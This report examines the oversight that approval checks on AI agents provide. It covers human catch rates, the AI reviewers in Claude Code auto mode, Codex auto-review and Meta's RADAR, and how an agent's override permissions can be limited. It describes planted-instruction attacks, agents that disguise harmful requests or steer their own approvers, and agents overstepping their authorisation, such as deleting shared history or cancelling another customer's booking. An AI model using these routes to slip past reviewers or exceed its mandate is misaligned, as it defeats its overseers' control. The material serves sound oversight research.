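An override permission weakens oversight only if the check it skips would have stopped something. Suppose the engineers at Tarn refuse 90 of every 100 dangerous commands that the maintenance agent proposes. Exempting the agent from approval would let all 100 run instead of 10. If the engineers refuse only 10, the exemption would let 100 run instead of 90. How much an override weakens oversight therefore depends on the catch rate of the approval it replaces, the share of dangerous actions that the approver refuses. Approval records don't show this rate, because they count refusals but not the dangerous requests that somebody approved.

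### What users do with permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

Many users have turned off the prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with an override, the "bypassPermissions" mode, already on. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code.

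A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the high rate that many users click by reflex. The comparison with plans gives some support to this inference, but a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, which doesn't show whether she would spot a dangerous command.

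The approval rate is also a poor reason to exempt an agent from seeking approval, even for requests that staff always approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires a known number of dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

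Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic's AI reviewer, the second model used in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts of all kinds, so testers late in a session refused clearly dangerous commands only slightly more often than that.

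Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the AI reviewer the default in its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the AI reviewer would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting planted instructions.

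The testers had nothing to lose by approving a deletion in a vendor's test environment, whereas a developer on her own machine could lose a week's work and might read more closely. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. The catch rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Fatigue could explain the fall over the session, but so could the mix of testers. Those who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more of them. Placing the dangerous command at a random point would help separate the two effects, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the point. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused.

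Anthropic also has data from people with real work at stake. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This suggests manual approval also lets a good deal through when users have something to lose. However, people choose their own mode, and they may do riskier work in one than in the other.

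### What independent experiments found

How much an approver catches depends heavily on what the approval prompt contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

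Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
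| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with added information, and reviewers needed about twice as long to use it. The further gain from rearranging the log is less certain, because the estimated difference is compatible with no effect. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

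Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The mix of requests may explain much of the gap. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw only one among many ordinary prompts. Real work is closer to what the testers saw, so 45% is probably too high an estimate for a busy developer.

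People outside software also approve many actions they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Only 20.6% of them let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them may have been happy with the call, so an approval here isn't always a mistake.

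The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited and that by the three-hundredth routine request a person is ready to keep clicking, so a system that asks five times can protect better than one that asks about everything. Yan's results show that fewer prompts don't always make people more careful. In a second group, a model handled eight of the harmless actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the first group. A third group wrote rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, but blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it asked they usually said yes. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument about long sessions.

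Reports of real damage show that agents prompt users too often and with too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often users prevented harm.

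### Does a colleague's review catch more?

A permission prompt is a weaker check than Tarn's two approvals. The closest well-studied equivalent to those approvals is code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed code change, often called a pull request.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. It contained a well-known type of security flaw that needs no specialist knowledge to spot. The participants didn't know that the study was about security. Braz and colleagues then warned them that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 still didn't find it. The other 86 (59%) did, some of them only after the warning. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises a later experiment by the same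 group, which found evidence that telling reviewers to look for security problems helps them find some.

More review time also seems to help. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. According to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), the sample contained 516 catches and 374 misses, and longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect. The researchers selected cases of both kinds, so these counts don't give a catch rate.

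In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They averaged 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an approver's confidence is weak evidence that the work is sound.

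Seeing the agent fail openly didn't make the programmers better at finding hidden defects overall. They resolved about 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Timing may matter, though, because they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small to show whether a visible failure briefly makes reviewers more careful.

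Reviewers in a workplace may also have less time than participants in an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half.

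The lost human reviews did no obvious harm, as the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. Those reviews may have caught little, or the company's automated reviews, which grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may have caught the same problems. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many kinds of defect, and a security hole that nobody has noticed would be one of them.

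Evidence from other projects is mixed on how much agent-written code people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and visible human involvement in only 15.9%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the unreviewed share in its data fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. These figures don't measure how thorough the reviews were. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be paying less attention, although larger changes could also lower the rate.

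### Adding a second check

If a person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and an AI reviewer catches 89%, an organisation might want to use both. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the person would miss about 864 and the AI reviewer would miss 110. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 95 of the same commands (0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095).

Anthropic's figures show that the testers' mistakes and the AI reviewer's mistakes were not independent. The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the AI reviewer allowed. The number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed can be found by subtraction.

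| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. As a result, 110 of the 1,053 commands passed both checks, or about 104 per 1,000. The AI reviewer alone let through 110 per 1,000, so adding a person stopped about 6 more per 1,000. That is about two-fifths of the reduction expected if the two checks were independent.

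Some commands are probably hard for either a person or a model to recognise as dangerous. If they see only a script's name, for example, both can miss what the script does. An attacker who disguises a command to fool one may well fool the other.

In the study, the testers and the AI reviewer judged the commands separately. In practice, a person who knows that a model has already approved an action may read it less carefully. The model's opinion can also steer the person's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which some developers started from a ChatGPT review that, on average, missed more than half of the planted problems. They found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked without it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of this kind, saying that AI-written reviews increased the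 number of minor issues experts found but not the number of serious ones.

The figures above assume that either the person or the AI reviewer can stop a command. If the person could instead overrule the AI reviewer's refusals, and behaved like Anthropic's testers, the 800 commands that the person approved would run, along with the 116 that the AI reviewer had allowed. That makes about 870 in 1,000, slightly more than with the person alone. Someone who sees a refusal and the reason for it would probably be more careful than the testers were, but the AI reviewer's benefit would depend on that care.

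If two human approvers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 747 in 1,000 would still pass both. More would pass if the second approver assumed the first had read the request and so checked it less carefully.

### Which approvals this evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for frequent prompts that show one command with little context. When approval catches about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the day goes on, overriding it removes little oversight.

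Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% said the same. A developer can therefore review code carefully but approve agent actions carelessly, so an organisation can't judge one check by how well its staff perform the other.

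Anthropic, too, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in its earlier post it calls the AI reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches it off and verifies each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

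The engineer at Tarn who saved the column of old freight rates was making that kind of decision. She had the exact command, time to think about it, and knowledge of the invoicing job that the agent lacked. None of these experiments measured how often someone in her position refuses a bad production change, or how often a second signatory stops a bad payment. The code studies come closest, and they suggest a catch rate well above 13.6% but far below 100%.

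This difference matters when deciding whether to grant an override. If Tarn's engineers catch 13.6% of harmful changes, exempting the agent lets about 16% more of them through. If they catch 39%, as the programmers did with hidden defects, it lets about 64% more through. Tarn could estimate its own rate by placing a few dangerous-looking requests in the queue, with execution disabled, and counting how many its engineers refuse.

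## Can an AI system be the approver?

Tarn could have an AI reviewer approve or refuse the maintenance agent's requests in place of the two engineers. The agent would still have to ask before deleting the column of old freight rates. The reviewer would hold approval authority, which is an override permission, and the agent would hold no override permission. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents that work this way, and Meta uses a similar system to approve changes to its own code.

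### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the setting in March 2026 as a research preview. Suppose an engineer at Tarn asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete some files from a shared server. As Anthropic describes the process, the command goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks whether the action needs a review. Reading and searching files does not, and neither does an action that the user has allowed in advance with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the engineer can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.
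2. The reviewer gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point and run.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, which cover such things as mass deletion and disabling logs, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
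4. If the reviewer still refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If the session is running unattended, it ends.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file. A separate filter scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

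Removing so much hides useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

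### How auto-review differs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as using the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews these requests instead of the user. The second agent approves or denies each one and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end Codex's current turn.

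OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, but it is also more exposed to text planted by an attacker and to the agent's own account of why an action is safe.

The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and may still refuse it if the organisation's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

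*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times, so the reviewer reduced interruptions 240-fold, in line with the paper's general figure of about 200.

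These numbers measure convenience. A reviewer that approved every request would score even better on them, because it would never interrupt anyone. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but this agreement is weak evidence of good judgement if many users approve by reflex.

### What the reviewer cannot grant

OpenAI describes auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same size, and the agent can make the same requests as before. If Tarn replaced its two engineers with an AI reviewer, the maintenance agent would still have no direct connection to the production database and would still have to file each command for review.

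Auto mode follows the same principle for the actions it reviews, and in some ways it is stricter than manual approval. By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already configured for the project. Anthropic says the reviewer blocks writes to a team's cloud storage, for example, until someone adds that storage to the settings. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. For those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

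For file edits in the project, however, switching to auto mode works as an exemption. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode asks the user before most edits, whereas auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project without review.

An agent that rarely has to wait also gets more done. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. If the reviewer misses a fixed share of harmful actions, an agent that attempts more of them will do more harm in total, even with the same permissions.

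### How often does an AI reviewer get it wrong?

A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. In March 2026, Anthropic published rates for both errors, with and without the slower second check.

| Test | Error counted | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
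| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

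In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

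In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study focused on this kind of consent, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instruction left open how much the agent should change or how risky the change was. Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the four kinds of task as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether the user had authorised each one, and people verified its judgements.

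Auto mode failed to block 81% of the unauthorised actions. Machine Heart's counts and Ji and colleagues' percentages together show where the failures occurred.

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Reviewer allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never reached the reviewer | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode didn't review 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions (36%), because the agent made those changes by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't check. Of the 91 actions it did review, it missed 64 (70%). Unreviewed edits therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the overall miss rate of 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Anthropic used actions that someone had already recognised as going too far, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed theirs close to the line between authorised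 and unauthorised. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode. The rate should be below 81% in an organisation where staff give precise instructions, and could be well above 17% where they write "clean up the old jobs" on a shared system.

The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions that reached it, a false-alarm rate of 32%. That rate may overstate the problem, because *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which presents another test of such reviewers, points out that holding an action back can be defensible when the authorisation really is ambiguous.

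*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes a cleaner way to test for consent. Its benchmark keeps the request the same and changes only the evidence that someone authorised it. At Tarn, the agent would ask to delete the same column in two scenarios. In one, the database's owner has delegated the decision to the person giving the instruction, and in the other, the owner has withdrawn that delegation. A reviewer that gives the same answer both times is ignoring whether the command was authorised.

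### Later tests

Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the spring. In the August study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research also tested it with artificial attacks. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but these attacks included some that Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

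Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but an average of just 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, which means auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version soon after the test. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher, Rehberger, later got attacks past auto mode in most of a handful of runs.

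OpenAI's own tests gave higher catch rates. Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial attacks that used planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack. It falls to 90.2% when they include others, such as destructive deletion, though they consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

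### What Meta's results show

Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets software approve changes to its production code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, which means merging them into the company's code. Many come from RACER, an AI agent that follows standing instructions for one type of job, such as removing code that nothing uses. Before one of RACER's changes can land without human review, it has to pass several checks:

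1. The standing instructions must have a good record, with no production incidents in the past 60 days, few reversals and few rejections by people. RADAR also limits how many changes they can land each day.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, including code that falls under US financial-reporting law.
3. A statistical model scores the risk that the change will cause harm, chiefly a production incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for instructions with a strong record.
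4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
5. The change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR also lets a program's changes skip the AI reviewer if the program makes the same mechanical edit every time and engineers have approved it once.

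Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Adams and colleagues say these are not causal estimates, because RADAR selects low-risk changes.

Their own description of the risk model shows how much selection alone can affect incident rates. They suggest that the model might flag the riskiest 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged changes would contain 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would contain 40, a rate of about 0.44%. The flagged changes would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident, before anyone had reviewed either group. RADAR's usual limits are stricter than this and apply in addition to its other exclusions, although one part of Meta has relaxed the risk-score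 limit so far that it hardly filters automated changes.

Selection would also help explain why incidents fell so much more than reversals, since the risk model mainly predicts incidents. Meta calculates its rates by dividing by all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of those. If every incident came from a landed change, the incident rate per landed change would be about 1.6 times the reported rate, which would still leave a wide gap.

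Meta's experts examined the remaining incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a person would have missed them too. Meta runs the system, and its experts made this judgement in hindsight. Meta could measure the AI reviewer's effect by randomly assigning changes that pass every other check to either RADAR or a person.

Meta's experience shows that a company can let software approve hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes while incidents stay rare. It is much weaker evidence about changes that only look routine. RADAR's AI reviewer treats the removal of unused code as safe, and the column of old freight rates at Tarn also looked unused. A reviewer that could not see the invoicing job might well have approved the column's deletion.

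### When the requester can influence the approver

At Meta, one AI system writes a change and another approves it. This provides a second opinion only if the system writing the change can't steer the one approving it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss that one agent is able to steer another, because each set of permissions may look reasonable on its own.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such combinations. The theory asks what an agent could bring about through the other agents it can influence, in addition to what it may do itself. It relies on two relations between agents:

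- **Gating.** Agent U gates agent V if U holds an approval that can open up something V has access to. The organisation has to write down which approvals open which resources.
- **Influence.** U influences V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can communicate directly, and if a score for the pair reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses.

Parisel calls two combinations of approval and influence collusion, although neither requires the agents to intend anything. In both, agent V needs agent U's approval. In authorisation composition, U also influences V, directly or through other agents, so U can release a resource to V and steer what V does with it. In decision manipulation, V influences U, so V can shape U's approval decision. A further test checks for influence between parts of the business that should stay separate.

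Auto mode faces a problem close to authorisation composition when one agent delegates part of its work to another, called a subagent. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it asks for would look authorised to the reviewer. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task before the first agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. The reviewer also checks the subagent's actions at the end, but only adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem then.

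Parisel uses an invented company as an example. One agent seeks the release of a restricted item and writes its evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release the item. Parisel's model tests for decision manipulation by calculating how strongly the first agent influences the second.

The score measures how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. For two resources it is

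F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. The model takes the highest score among pairs that combine something the first agent can write with something the second can read. Here that pair is a market-risk report in Finance and a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the score is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875.

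The threshold in the example is also 0.21875, so the result depends on whether equality counts. Parisel's formal definition includes scores equal to the threshold, so the model flags decision manipulation. But an earlier passage in the paper calls influence high only when it exceeds the threshold. Under that wording, the model would flag neither the manipulation nor the example's one case of authorisation composition, which has the same score. Parisel probably intended the formal definition, since the abstract also uses "at or above", but an organisation using the model would have to settle the point first.

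The score also ignores how much the approver relies on the requester. Their exchange happens through the review queue and doesn't involve the market-risk report or the deployment policy. If both agents worked only with resources in one small team, at depth 3, the score would be at most about 0.0156. At Parisel's threshold, the model would flag nothing, even if the requester supplied all the evidence the approver read. This could easily happen with Tarn's maintenance agent and an AI reviewer for the same database.

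Tarn could lower the threshold, but at zero the model would report almost every AI reviewer, because a reviewer has to read something from the agent it reviews. The model records whether a channel exists but not what passes through it, so removing the agent's explanations, as auto mode does, would not change the result.

Parisel also notes that the model doesn't represent time or the order of actions, and that its distance measure treats reading a resource the same as deleting it. The paper is a single-author preprint that doesn't test the model on a real organisation, so nobody knows how many of the model's reports would be useful.

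Self-approval is simpler to detect because it involves no influence score, so the threshold doesn't matter. An agent that gates itself can approve its own access, and Parisel reports this separately as a breach of separation of duties. If Tarn put the maintenance agent on the list of approvers for its own requests, the check would find it.

However, the check compares identities, so Tarn could run two copies of the maintenance agent under different names and let one approve the other's requests. Both copies may well make the same mistake about the old freight rates, because they share a model and instructions. A reviewer with its own instructions and a narrower job is more independent, but it may still run on the same model as the working agent. In Ji and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and a Sonnet model reviewed it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026),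 which used Claude models to grade the reviews of other Claude models, acknowledges that language models can favour outputs like their own. None of the tests of auto mode or auto-review described here measured whether a reviewer is more lenient towards an agent that runs on its own model.

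## How should an agent's override permission be defined and limited?

Suppose Tarn decides that its maintenance agent must sometimes change production without waiting for an engineer or an AI reviewer. If an administrator writes only "the maintenance agent may skip approval", the permission will cover the emergency she has in mind and every other change to production for as long as the agent exists.

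A complete definition has ten parts: the holder, the rule waived, the resources, the type of action, the triggering condition, the duration, the number of uses, the second party, the record and the means of revocation.

### The holder and the rule

The override permission should be assigned to the agent's own identity. An exemption for the engineer who operates the agent would also cover every other program running under her account and bring back the problems of inherited authority.

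The definition should also name one exact rule, because platforms often bundle several rules into one policy. On GitLab, a code-hosting platform, one approval policy can require two approvals and also stop authors from approving their own changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, the platform doesn't enforce the policy for a change that qualifies for an exemption. A company that exempted an account only to spare it the wait for a second approval would therefore also lose the ban on self-approval.

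Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for checking cloud resources against an organisation's rules, allows narrow exemptions. In Microsoft's example, a resource that its owners plan to delete by the end of the quarter is exempt from two rules in a larger group, but the rest still apply. The exemption records who requested it, who approved it, the approval date, a ticket number and an expiry date. Azure's exemptions are for resources, not agents, but an agent's override permission could record the same details.

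### Resources and actions

An override that doesn't list the resources it covers applies everywhere the rule does. Sometimes a narrow change to the rule makes an override unnecessary. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes a rule that blocks JAR files (packages of compiled Java code) everywhere except in one folder that a build tool needs. The exception applies to everyone, so no agent needs an override.

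The system may not enforce the limits in a role's description. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a Microsoft role for managing AI agents' identities also let its holders take over accounts unrelated to agents, a flaw that Microsoft has since patched. Before relying on an override limited to one table, Tarn should test whether it also works on another.

The class of action should describe what the agent may do, not what it should achieve. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, discussed a press report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. It achieved the user's goal in a way the user hadn't approved. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. If Tarn's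 override allowed the agent to "fix slow searches" rather than "rebuild an existing index", the agent could argue that it was allowed to delete a column.

### Condition, duration and number of uses

An override needs a triggering condition. Without one, the agent can use it when there is no emergency, and the emergency route becomes the normal one, as it did in the Norwegian hospitals. The agent also mustn't be able to create the condition. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to permit an action. If someone calls something an emergency in a support ticket, the agent may have a reason to investigate, but the ticket doesn't authorise an override. The override should depend on something the agent can't write, such as an incident that Tarn's monitoring system opens.

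An override with no end date stays in force until someone remembers to remove it. Expiry is optional in Azure Policy, but Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire* recommends that every temporary waiver end within a set maximum period. Azure keeps an expired exemption as a record but no longer applies it. Zhou and Zhang note that when an action is delayed, the approval under which an agent prepared it can end before the action runs. If Tarn's deployment system checks the expiry only when the agent files a request, a command filed at 2:59 could run at 4:00 under an override that ended at 3:00. The system has to check again just before it runs the command.

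A time limit alone allows hundreds of commands in half an hour, so the definition should also limit the number of uses. A simple budget counts each use equally, and a more elaborate one could deduct more for each further use. Retries complicate the count because, if the confirmation of a command gets lost, the agent may send the command again without knowing that it has already run. Tarn can give each request a number and have the system return the first result when the same number arrives twice.

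### Second party, record and revocation

The second party must be someone other than the agent and its operator. For example, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, someone with write access other than the person who requested the work must give approval before automated jobs run on a draft by GitHub's coding agent. When an override removes the need for prior consent, the second party can still receive an alert, cancel the action or review it afterwards.

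An override should be granted by someone outside the team that wants it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has two procedures for exempting an account from its code-scanning rule. Where the organisation-wide rule applies, a team files a ticket and a central team marks the account as exempt. Where a repository has its own version of the rule, its administrators can add the account themselves. The ticket takes longer, but it prevents a team from approving its own request. Azure Policy has a similar safeguard. A person who controls a resource can exempt it only if they also have a separate permission over the rules being waived.

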